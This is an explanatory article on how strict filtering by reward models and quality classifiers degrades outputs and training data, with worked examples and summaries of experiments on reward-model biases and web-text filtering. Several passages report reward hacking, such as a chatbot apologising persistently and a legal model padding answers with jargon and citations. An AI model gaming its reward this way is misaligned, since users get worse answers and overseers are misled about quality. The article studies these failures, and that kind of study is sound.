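### A pool with a few florid replies

Suppose that 98% of a chatbot's replies are plain. Their quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scorer gives each one a score equal to its quality. The other 2% are florid and have quality −1, but the scorer overrates ornate writing, so their scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 1.

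| Threshold | Replies kept | Florid share of kept replies | Mean quality of kept replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 4% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 17% | 10% | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 7.9% | 17% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 31% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.45% | 71% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 94% | −0.67 |

Mean quality peaks at a threshold of about 1.6, which keeps the top 6.7%. Beyond about 3.2, or the top 0.3%, the kept replies are worse on average than the unfiltered pool.

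The florid share grows because the two kinds thin out at different rates. At score s, the ratio of florid to plain replies is

(0.02 / 0.98) · e^(2s − 2)

so each extra point of score multiplies the ratio by e², or about 7.4. At a score of 0 there is one florid reply for every 360 plain ones. Just below 3 the two are equally common, and above that florid replies are the majority. The plain replies that pass do keep improving, and at a threshold of 4 their mean quality is 4.2. But they make up only 6% of what the filter keeps.

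None of these distributions has a heavy tail, and the scorer makes no error on 98% of the pool. The decline comes from one small group whose scores are high for a reason unrelated to quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, because the relation between score and quality that holds in most of the pool reverses near the top.

### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

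This scorer does very well on the usual tests. Its scores correlate with quality at 0.91 across the whole pool, and it ranks about 97% of random pairs correctly. It gets roughly three-quarters of the pairs that compare a florid reply with a plain one wrong, but these make up only 3.9% of random pairs, so the errors barely affect its overall accuracy. If a reward model trained on random pairs made the same mistake, correcting it would improve training performance very little, and a developer testing the model would have trouble noticing it.

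Correlation is no better as a guide to how strict a filter can be. Keeping the top 0.05% of the florid pool gives a mean quality of −0.67, but with independent normal noise and the same correlation of 0.91, it would give about 3.2. For errors that follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a cautious rule that a filter should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the pool, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 that means keeping at least about half, and safely keeping only the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. In the florid pool the rule would keep at least 47%, although quality peaks when the filter keeps 6.7%. Under normal noise no limit is needed. The rule is a useful warning that a high correlation guarantees little, but it can't be used to set a threshold when the kind of error is unknown.

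In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how the location of a scorer's errors affects the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their scorers are correct in one part of the quality range and exactly reversed in another. A scorer that reverses the order of the best replies looks acceptable under light optimisation, but its results collapse as optimisation increases. One that ranks only the best 10% correctly soon does nearly as well as a perfect scorer.

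The damage a threshold does also depends on which replies the scorer ranks highest. If the scorer reverses the order within the best tenth, keeping the top 1% selects replies around the 90th percentile of true quality, while keeping the top 10% would have averaged the 95th. The selected replies are still good, so this does less damage than the florid example, where bad replies displace good ones. Wrongly rejecting good replies also matters less. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that when a yes-or-no scorer makes this mistake, best-of-n improves more slowly, and drawing more samples makes up for it.

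Real reward models overrate particular kinds of reply. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes one that scored a wrong answer to a maths problem at the 99.8th percentile. The answer was long and laid out in steps, but it ignored the required format. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies, and the chatbot trained against it apologised persistently until training collapsed. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest a shared cause. A reward model compresses many human concerns into one number, and surface traits such as length or an authoritative tone still affect that number because they are easy to detect. Strong optimisation then leads to kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, so training had not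 corrected its reliance on those traits there. The survey presents this as a hypothesis, and the two cases illustrate it but do not show how common such faults are.

### When strict filtering is safe

Many scorers are accurate on the items they score highest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 replies per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of replies were correct at least as often as the average reply. The six exceptions were all in code generation, where the programs that one reward model, InternLM2-7B, scored highest out of 32 were correct 17 percentage points less often than programs picked at random. However, the test measured only correctness, and a scorer can be good at spotting correct answers while overrating a style. With 32 replies per prompt, the test also couldn't reveal a fault confined to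 the top 1%.

How a scorer's input is presented can also matter. In a separate test, Gui and colleagues used Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, to choose among up to 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When the model was given both question and answers, accuracy showed no clear decline as the number of answers grew. When it was given only the answers, accuracy peaked with 4 to choose from and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder produced no clear decline, so the missing question wasn't the whole cause. Gui and colleagues suspect that the changed chat format was partly responsible.

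A strict filter is also safe if the pool contains nothing that the scorer overrates. If the florid replies had the same distribution of scores as the plain ones, they would make up 2% of the kept replies at every threshold, and mean quality would keep rising as the threshold became stricter. Overrated replies do less harm when they are rarer. If florid replies made up 0.2% of the pool instead of 2%, mean quality would peak at 2.5, with the filter keeping about the top 0.3% of replies instead of the top 6.7%.

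A mild cut may stop well before overrated items dominate the filtered set. Keeping the top 10% of the original florid pool gives a mean quality of 1.40, close to the highest any threshold can give. But repeated mild cuts add up to a strict one. If a chatbot reproduced each filtered set exactly, a second top-10% cut with the same scorer would lower mean quality to 0.78, and a third to −0.48.

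## Why can highly scored outputs be less natural?

In the florid pool, strict filtering did harm because the scorer overrated one kind of reply. But outputs can become less natural even when the scorer makes no mistakes, because naturalness depends on the whole set of outputs and a scorer rates one item at a time. Many real scorers also err by overrating surface features such as length or technical wording.

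### Naturalness belongs to a set of outputs

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, define naturalness for machine translation. A system's translations are perfectly natural if no observer can reliably tell them from a collection of texts written in the target language. If Q is the distribution of the system's outputs over all inputs, and R is the distribution of the reference collection, then

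naturalness = −D(Q, R)

D can be any measure of distance between distributions that is zero only when the two are identical, such as KL divergence. The highest possible naturalness is therefore zero.

The developer chooses R, the reference. Flamich and colleagues prefer texts originally written in the target language to human translations, which are often recognisable as translations ("translationese"). They also allow a developer to remove slurs from the reference, or to use a different reference for each subject area.

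This definition applies to a system's outputs as a whole, not to single sentences. "My teacher is nice" is ordinary English, but a system that gave this translation for every input would be very unnatural. A system that ignored its input and returned random sentences from the reference would be perfectly natural, even though its translations would be useless.

### Why accuracy and naturalness conflict

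A translation system also has to be accurate. An accuracy metric compares each translation with a reference translation, the source text or both, and the system's accuracy is its average score. Let A(N) be the highest accuracy that any system can reach while having a naturalness of at least N. Flamich and colleagues prove two things about this curve:

1. A(N) never rises as N rises.
2. If D is convex in its first argument, as KL divergence is, A(N) is concave.

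The first part holds because requiring more naturalness leaves fewer systems to choose from. The second holds because two systems on the curve can be mixed by flipping a coin for each input to decide which one translates it. The mixture's accuracy is the average of the two accuracies and, by convexity, its distance from the reference is at most the average of the two distances. The curve therefore can't dip below a straight line between two of its points. Near the high-accuracy end, each further equal gain in accuracy reduces naturalness by at least as much as the one before, and usually by more.

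A flat line would satisfy both parts, so the theorem alone doesn't establish a conflict between accuracy and naturalness. The most accurate system is perfectly natural only if its output distribution equals R. Flamich and colleagues require that R not depend on the source language, because natural English should be the same whether the original was German or Japanese. They argue, but don't prove, that an exact match would then be a remarkable coincidence. For the case where R consists of human translations, they prove that if source texts can have more than one valid translation, then even when a metric's best system matches the human translators, some arbitrarily small change in the mix of texts will end the match.

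One example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but loses the information that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information, but English speakers rarely say this. Japanese honorifics pose the same problem, because a completely accurate English version would have to spell out the social relation between the speakers.

This also explains why optimising a metric can first help naturalness and later harm it. A poor system is far below the curve. It drops words and garbles grammar, and correcting these faults improves both accuracy and naturalness. Once the system reaches the curve, any further gain in accuracy makes the output less natural, as with "female teacher". The metric may be measuring accuracy perfectly, even though the result looks like over-optimisation.

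### What the translation data show

Flamich and colleagues tested these ideas on WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual translation competition. They had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English test sentence. For each sentence, they picked the candidate with the best weighted sum of accuracy and predictability, and repeated this for a wide range of weights. They measured accuracy with two metrics: chrF, which counts shared character sequences, and Comet, which is learned. They measured predictability as the average log-probability per token under Gemma 2, a small language model. They used predictability to represent naturalness because 20,000 German news texts were more predictable under Gemma than the output of any system in the competition.

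The selections traced a falling, concave curve for both metrics. This is weaker support for the theorem than it may seem, because picking the best weighted sum from a fixed set of candidates can't produce a rising or convex curve. The exercise does show that the most accurate candidates were often not the most predictable ones. When nearly all the weight is on accuracy, the selection is also a form of best-of-1,024, although the metrics used a reference translation, which a scorer for new data usually doesn't have.

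Predictability has another weakness as a measure of naturalness, which Flamich and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Average predictability improves both when outputs move closer to the reference and when they become less varied, so a system that relied on a few stock phrases could score well.

The human ratings are better evidence. In professional-style evaluations of three language pairs, raters had marked individual errors in the competitors' translations, which Flamich and colleagues sorted into accuracy and fluency errors. Among the weaker systems, the more accurate ones were also more fluent, but among the strongest, higher accuracy went with lower fluency, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. The system from the company Unbabel led on the automatic metrics and had strong accuracy ratings, but its fluency was weaker, and people judged other systems better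 overall. Flamich and colleagues attribute this to optimisation for Comet. However, they compared different companies' systems rather than training one system to several levels of Comet. The raters also marked errors in single translations, so they couldn't have detected a loss of variety across the set.

Scores from learned metrics kept improving with fluency for longer than scores from older metrics that count overlapping words or characters. This suggests that a better scorer delays the conflict between score and fluency.

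The result is about accuracy metrics, so it doesn't show that every scorer makes outputs unnatural. A reward model has no reference reply to compare with, and a quality classifier for web pages has no source text. The proof that the curve never rises would work for any score averaged over outputs, but it also allows the curve to be flat. If a scorer gave every acceptable reply the same score, a developer could maximise it and still reproduce the human distribution. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular scorer conflicts with naturalness.

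### What a threshold does to naturalness

The same definition applies to a filtered dataset if Q is the distribution of the kept items. If the pool is human text and also serves as the reference, the distance starts at zero. Keeping only a fraction q of the items raises it to ln(1/q), even with a perfect scorer. Someone who can run the scorer will quickly notice the filtering. If the threshold keeps the top half, ten random items from the unfiltered pool would all pass only about once in 1,000 tries, so a set of ten passing items has almost certainly been filtered. An ordinary reader can't see the scores and may not notice any difference.

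Moving away from the raw pool can be an improvement. Web text includes spam, menus and error messages, and few developers want a model that sounds like the average page. If they judge naturalness against edited human prose, filtering can bring the training data closer to that standard.

Model output also differs from human work before any filtering. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies are broken, 64% are plain and 16% are polished, while people's replies are 80% plain and 20% polished. The scorer correctly ranks polished replies above plain ones and plain ones above broken ones. The last column shows the smallest share of replies that would have to change from one kind to another to match the human mix.

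| Replies kept | Broken | Plain | Polished | Distance from human mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 64% | 16% | 0.20 |
| Top 80% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Top 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Top 20% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |

A mild cut removes the broken replies, and the remaining set matches human writing exactly. Each stricter cut makes the set less like human writing, even though average quality keeps rising and the scorer makes no errors. Any single reply in the last row could have come from a person, so a reader would have to see many of them to notice that they are all polished.

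### Lost variety and single outputs that sound wrong

The bottom row of the table is an example of lost variety. A single output can also sound unnatural, for example if a chatbot apologises three times before giving a correct answer. Raters who see one output at a time can notice the needless apologies, but they can't tell that the heroine of every story has the same name.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a definition of "slop" as wording that appears orders of magnitude more often in model output than in human text, including character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions. The paper also describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on example replies preserved variety, while training directly on preference pairs reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,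 produced answers that all had roughly the same meaning. Agreement on a factual question may be what a developer wants, so these figures measure variety, not harm. The experiment suggests that fine-tuning need not narrow a model if the examples are varied.

Human raters may be part of the cause. The same paper describes a "typicality bias" among annotators, who prefer familiar text and so push models towards safe, common answers. A reward model that learns from such annotators will give familiar wording a small advantage, and a strict threshold will enlarge that advantage.

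Language models used as judges can also favor predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that judges that seem to favor their own writing are actually favoring text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text as a judge. A chatbot that writes in a narrow style therefore doesn't necessarily favor an equally narrow range of writing when used as a judge.

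The quality of generated text falls when the text is very predictable or very unpredictable, according to research that *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites, and making a model's word choices more random increases incoherence more than novelty. But human writing isn't the most predictable text. A scorer that favors predictable text can therefore help at first by removing incoherent outputs, then do harm as the threshold gets stricter by keeping only the blandest ones.

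### Which surface features do text scorers overrate?

A scorer can only learn from the features that distinguish the better examples in its training data, and these often include surface features. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models for undue reliance on length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confident wording, hedging and agreement with the user. Image scorers also have style biases. Showing that a text scorer overrates a feature requires changing that feature while keeping the content as constant as possible, then comparing the scorer's choices with people's.

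*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features. For each feature, a language model rewrote the answers to 100 questions to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote each result to undo the change, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. Three people judged each pair, and the paper compared their majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three large language models acting as judges.

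The models picked the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Averaged over all five features, their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The feature a model favours most isn't necessarily the one it overrates most. The reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases for structure, because people liked structure too, but in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. The language-model judges picked the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people picked it about half the time.

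The reward models' training data explain part of this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one had structure, 65.5% of the time. These modest advantages may reflect better content in the answers that happened to have the feature. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured only preferences and did not filter data or train a chatbot.

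#### Length and emoji

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, studied how a biased reward model selects replies. In about 60% of their training pairs, the preferred reply was the longer one. They trained one reward model on this data unchanged and another on the same data plus extra pairs, which compared replies to one prompt with replies to other prompts. These extra pairs weaken the link between surface features and being preferred. Each reward model then picked the reply it scored highest from several written by a 9-billion-parameter chatbot.

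| Scorer | Mean length, best of 8 | Mean length, best of 64 | Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length: best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 3,072 characters | 2,992 characters | 36.9% | 40.5% |
| Corrected reward model | 1,770 characters | 1,770 characters | 47.7% | 62.8% |

The ordinary model picked much longer replies, but stricter selection didn't lengthen them further. The adjusted win rate still rose, so the length bias reduced the benefit of selection without reversing it, at least up to n = 64. An AI judge decided the wins, so the figures don't measure how natural the replies sounded to people.

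To test the effect of emoji, Liu and colleagues put 10% of the preferred replies in the training data in bold, then added an emoji to 10% of the preferred replies. They trained both an ordinary and a corrected reward model on this data. They then added the emoji at random to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of a chatbot's replies and ran best-of-8 and best-of-64 selection. A scorer that ignored emoji would pick replies with emoji at the same rate as they occurred among the candidates. The ordinary model was more susceptible to the emoji than the corrected one. It was also more susceptible when they used the opening "Sure, here is the response:" instead of an emoji.

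Such a fault is more dangerous when n is larger. If 5% of replies contain an emoji, 34% of prompts will have at least one such reply among 8 candidates, and 96% will have at least one among 64. With 64 candidates, a scorer that always favoured emoji could therefore fill almost the whole training set with them. Because the researchers planted the fault, the test shows how easily a reward model picks up a bias but not how common this one is. The test used best-of-n and no reinforcement learning.

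Reinforcement learning can also lengthen replies. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, training with a standard reinforcement-learning method made a 3-billion-parameter chatbot's replies 43% longer on average and an 8-billion-parameter chatbot's 15% longer. Win rates adjusted for length also rose, from 15.5% to 21.9% for the smaller model and from 22.9% to 28.4% for the larger one, so the longer replies were also somewhat better by the AI judge's standards.

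#### Apologies and legal wording

One of the faulty reward models described earlier gave high scores to replies containing apologies. An apology suits a reply that corrects an error, but a scorer overrates apologies if it rewards them everywhere. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants compared chatbot apologies for mistakes and most often chose the kind that explained what had gone wrong, although some found these apologies insincere or too submissive.

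Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to sound like a lawyer. Their scorer was a hand-written formula that rewarded legal citations, legal terms and length and ignored whether the answer was right. They used reinforcement learning on yes-or-no legal questions and tested the model on 320 others:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
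| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Answers with a clear yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Most of the fall in accuracy came from missing answers. The instructions asked for the yes or no at the end, but the model could write only 256 tokens (word pieces), and it learned to use nearly all of them. Many answers were probably cut off before the verdict. Only about 35 answers included a verdict, and about 66% of those were correct, compared with 56% before training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about legal reasoning. It also doesn't show that learned scorers overrate legal language, since this scorer wasn't trained on preferences. It does show how far a model's wording can shift when the scorer measures only surface features, and the jargon results from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggest that learned scorers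 partly share this weakness.

#### Style against substance

Style can outweigh correctness even in an ordinary reward model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tested one on RM-Bench, where the correct reply is the more elaborately written one in easy pairs and the plainer one in hard pairs. The model picked the correct reply in 87.6% of easy pairs but only 42.0% of hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Correcting the model for style raised its accuracy on hard pairs to 54.3% but lowered it on easy pairs to 74.0%. Average accuracy over the easy, normal and hard pairs fell only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.7%, so the correction mostly exchanged errors on hard pairs for errors on easy ones.

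*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one feature redirects optimisation to others, because reward models rely on several related features at once. It also reports that two methods for removing length bias lowered the models' overall agreement with annotators and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer reply. A blanket penalty on a feature like length applies even when that feature is a sign of quality.

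### Perhaps users want a consistent style

Some of these features may be what users want. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), people preferred longer outputs 62% of the time and outputs with lists 69% of the time. A chatbot that writes more lists than a person would may therefore be more useful.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, give this objection broader support. They measured human-like tone by using the language model GPT-2 to calculate how much more probable a text is after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". Across more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets, people tended to prefer replies with a less human-like tone. In a smaller study, users found that phrases such as "happy to help" added length without information, and they found "I can imagine that feeling" misleading from a machine.

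These results are evidence against using human conversation as the reference for a chatbot, but not against naturalness in general, because Cheng and colleagues measured tone rather than closeness to a body of human work. A good encyclopaedia article is human writing, yet it would score low on their measure. A developer who wants an impersonal assistant can use such articles as the reference and check whether filtering brings the outputs closer to them. A style that readers recognise as machine-made is harder to justify in literary translation or fiction.

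The objection also fails for features that people don't want. In the five-feature experiment, it is fairly convincing for structure, where the reward models mostly agreed with the human majority, but weak for jargon and vagueness, where they mostly didn't.

Filtering on a real preference can still make outputs more uniform than anyone wanted. Suppose half the replies in a pool contain lists, and a scorer exactly reproduces the 69% preference for lists from *AlpacaFarm*. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, replies with lists must score 0.70 standard deviations higher on average. They then make up 64% of the top half, 78% of the top tenth, 88% of the top hundredth and 92% of the top thousandth. The raters behind the 69% figure compared two replies at a time. Someone who prefers the reply with a list in most of these comparisons may still tire of a chatbot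 that uses lists in 90% of its replies, and pairwise ratings can't show this.

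## What happens to language models when web text is filtered more strictly?

If a scorer overrates some kinds of text or selects too few kinds, models trained on filtered web pages should improve at first and then get worse as the filter becomes stricter. Gao tested this in 2021, when developers commonly assumed that stricter filtering always produced better training data. His results and those of later, larger experiments depend heavily on whether the stricter filter also reduced the amount of training text, and on what the experimenters measured.

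### A peak with the amount of data held fixed

Gao copied the GPT-3 developers' filter. He trained a small classifier to tell ordinary Common Crawl pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and then applied their soft threshold. He made six training sets of 40 gigabytes each, using increasingly strict settings that discarded 41%, 64%, 76%, 83%, 88% and 93% of the pages.

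Average accuracy rose and then fell, but results differed widely across the 13 tasks. Several stayed near chance or were too noisy to show a trend. On most of the others, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at different settings, and on almost every task some milder filter beat the strictest one. Even the strictest setting moved the distribution of pages by less than 2.7 nats, so the decline began fairly early. The GPT-3 developers had discarded about 98.7% of their pages, more than Gao did at any setting. His error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

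Gao suspected that the filter was removing good text that didn't resemble OpenWebText2. He trained another classifier to tell books from OpenWebText pages and used it to measure how much of each training set looked like a book. That share stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of the pages, then dropped sharply. A filter that selected for quality in general should have raised the share, since spam looks nothing like a book. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel, also fell, but only once the filter discarded about 80% of the pages.

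This suggests that missing kinds of text caused part of the decline. Gao attributes the decline to regressional Goodhart, but ordinary scoring noise would only have slowed the gains. A filter that gradually removes fiction and medical text can lower accuracy on tasks that need them, even if every page it keeps is good. The evidence is indirect, because Gao didn't restore the books to see whether accuracy recovered.

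### Why a classifier ranks pages by a ratio

Nait Saada and colleagues give a more exact account of what such a classifier selects. Dividing the top and bottom of the ideal score, p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x)), by p_web(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_trusted(x) / p_web(x)

The score rises with the likelihood ratio r, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r. This is why the classifier tends to give higher scores to pages unlike most of the web.

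A threshold on the score is therefore a threshold on r, which we can call τ. As with any hard cut at pass rate q, the probability of each surviving page grows by a factor of 1/q. Since p_web(x) equals p_trusted(x) / r(x), the distribution of the kept pages is

p_kept(x) = p_trusted(x) / (q · r(x)) if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The filtered set is a distorted copy of the trusted pile. It omits every part of that pile with a ratio below τ, however good that part is, and a stricter threshold excludes more of the pile.

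Suppose the trusted pile and the web contain four kinds of text in the shares below. The ratio of trusted share to web share is 20 for worked answers to questions, 2 for articles, 0.7 for casual posts and 0 for spam, so the filter removes spam first, then posts, then articles. The last column gives the smallest share of documents that would have to change kind for the mix to match the trusted pile.

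| Text | Worked answers | Articles | Casual posts | Spam | Distance from trusted pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted pile | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Whole web | 1% | 30% | 29% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Top 60% | 2% | 50% | 48% | 0% | 0.28 |
| Top 31% | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0.37 |
| Top 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |

Mild filtering makes the web text more similar to the trusted text, but strict filtering makes it less similar than it was before any filtering. The share of worked answers never falls as the filter gets stricter. If the developer's benchmark consists of questions that need such answers, scores on it may keep rising until only the top 1% of the web text is kept.

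### Higher benchmark scores, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a large web collection, with classifiers trained on five trusted piles, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the filtered text. They used only pass rates that left enough text to train on without repetition. They measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and loss on the trusted pile itself, which is how badly the model predicted the next token there.

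Accuracy generally rose as the filter got stricter, except with a classifier trained on mathematical web pages. The strictest cuts with that classifier lowered accuracy, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. Loss on the trusted pile fell and then rose again for every pile except the ARC-Easy questions themselves, and it was often lowest after a mild cut. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the pile worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text did.

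For a model that reproduces its training distribution exactly,

loss on the trusted pile = entropy of the trusted pile + KL(p_trusted ‖ p_kept)

The entropy doesn't depend on the filter, so a rising loss means the filtered text is becoming less like the trusted pile. A 350-million-parameter model only approximates its training data, but the likelihood-ratio prediction is specific enough to test another way. Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by classifier score and measured the loss on each. As the filter got stricter, loss on the top-scoring tenth kept falling, while loss on the bottom tenth rose steeply. Averaging the losses on all ten parts gives the U-shaped curve.

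The accuracy gains are compatible with this because ARC-Easy resembles the top-scoring part of the pile. The closer a tenth of KnowledgePile was to ARC-Easy in the embedding space, the better it matched performance on that test. CRISP, another method, resamples web text to match the trusted pile as a whole. With OpenOrca as the trusted pile, CRISP gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but also lower benchmark accuracy.

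In another experiment, the selected data outperformed the trusted data used to select it. The researchers first used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web, which gave them a trusted set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set to train a new classifier and kept the top 1% of the results. A model trained on those pages reached 53.8%. The paper's title, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, fits the loss curves better than this result, since keeping only 1% goes well beyond removing noise.

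It is less clear that the top-scoring pages are better in any general sense. Nait Saada and colleagues also trained models on separate bands of the score range and tested each model on all the bands. If the score measured quality, we might expect training on a higher band to help on lower ones too. When they made bad data by scrambling the words in some documents, models trained on cleaner sets mostly did better on dirtier test text. The classifier's bands did not follow this pattern. Models trained on middle bands predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middle of the range is more varied.

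The classifier also learned at least one irrelevant shortcut. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier gave short pages higher scores. Changing which OpenOrca documents it learned from didn't remove this bias, but using web examples as short as the trusted ones did.

### Results that favour a strict cut

Several other experiments compare thresholds by benchmark accuracy, and most of them support filtering quite hard. For *DataComp-LM*, the researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters on three cuts of the same ranked pages:

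| Pages kept | Core score, 22 tasks | MMLU | Extended score, 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| Top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |

The chosen threshold keeps the top 10% of the web text. Stricter filtering raised scores most on MMLU, a test of exam questions with four options each, but the model trained on the top 20% did no better on it than random guessing, which would score 25%. Over all 53 tasks, the two stricter thresholds are nearly tied, and the comparison includes none stricter than 10%.

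Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, filtered web text in 13 European languages with three small scorers. Each scorer had learned to copy a different language model's ratings of educational value, and a page had to pass all three. Using 2-billion-parameter models, they compared a threshold at each scorer's 60th percentile with one at its 70th, and measured how much probability the models gave to correct answers. The baseline was FineWeb2, which uses hand-written rules. By the end of training, the looser threshold had improved on the baseline by 4.6% with 4.8% more text, and the stricter one by 7.2% with 15.8% less text. Both thresholds are mild, since each scorer alone passes 40% or 30% of the pages, so the result is weak evidence about stricter ones.

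Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested different minimum scores for FineWeb-Edu on its scale from 0 to 5. Models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 28 billion tokens, had the best average accuracy when the minimum was 3. The finished dataset keeps 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%, which is close to the share kept in *DataComp-LM* with a different kind of scorer. Since every model saw the same number of tokens, the result is another sign that an intermediate threshold works best.

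A threshold that works well in one setting doesn't reliably work well in another. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on French and Spanish text chosen by a multilingual classifier. Keeping the top 15% instead of the top 10% raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1% in French and from 38.6% to 39.0% in Spanish. Changing only the random seed used to sample the classifier's training examples could shift the French average by 0.8 points, so the 1.5-point French gain is probably real, but the 0.4-point Spanish gain may not be. In Arabic, keeping 56% beat both 10% and 20%, but the researchers had to repeat the 10% set ten times and the 20% set five times to get enough text, so the repetition could explain some of the difference.

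*FLUX* (2026) reports a peak in scores that is easy to overinterpret. Its developers kept a page if either of two classifiers passed it, and they tried five pairs of thresholds. The pair that kept 26.9% of the text scored 50.7% on average. Looser pairs scored 50.1% to 50.3%, as did a slightly stricter pair that kept 26.4%. But the stricter pair used a much higher threshold for one classifier and a lower one for the other, so it selected a different mix of pages. Keeping half a percentage point less of the text can hardly explain its lower score.

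Percentages from different projects can also refer to different pools. The 10% in *DataComp-LM* is a share of the pages left after rule-based filtering and deduplication. When another group ran the whole *DataComp-LM* pipeline on a sample of raw web text, about 2% of the text was left.

### When there is enough computing power to use everything

A benchmark comparison that gives each model the same amount of fresh text leaves out a cost that matters to the largest developers. They may want to train on more text than a strict filter can supply. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which training set would be best for a developer who could afford any model size and any number of passes through the data. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it:

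| Filter | Text left |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words on the page | 50.4% |
| Limited repetition | 45.3% |
| English, according to a language classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these filters with similar ones | 13% |
| *DataComp-LM*, which adds duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered one. The unfiltered text gave the worst models when computing power was low and the best when it was highest. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on unfiltered text than on any filtered set once they had trained for long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. The 15-million-parameter model never looked likely to reach it for the four looser filters. The main measure was average loss on three collections of relatively clean or synthetic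 text, which should have favoured filtering, so the result is more impressive. Benchmark accuracy was noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

To test whether the crossover persists at larger scales, Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text outperformed RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, about three passes through 2 billion tokens and about ten through 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, raw text never outperformed RefinedWeb on the largest sample. If these trends extend to all 240 trillion tokens of the *DataComp-LM* pool, the crossover would occur near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for frontier training runs and ten times the size of the largest runs in a forecast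 for 2030.

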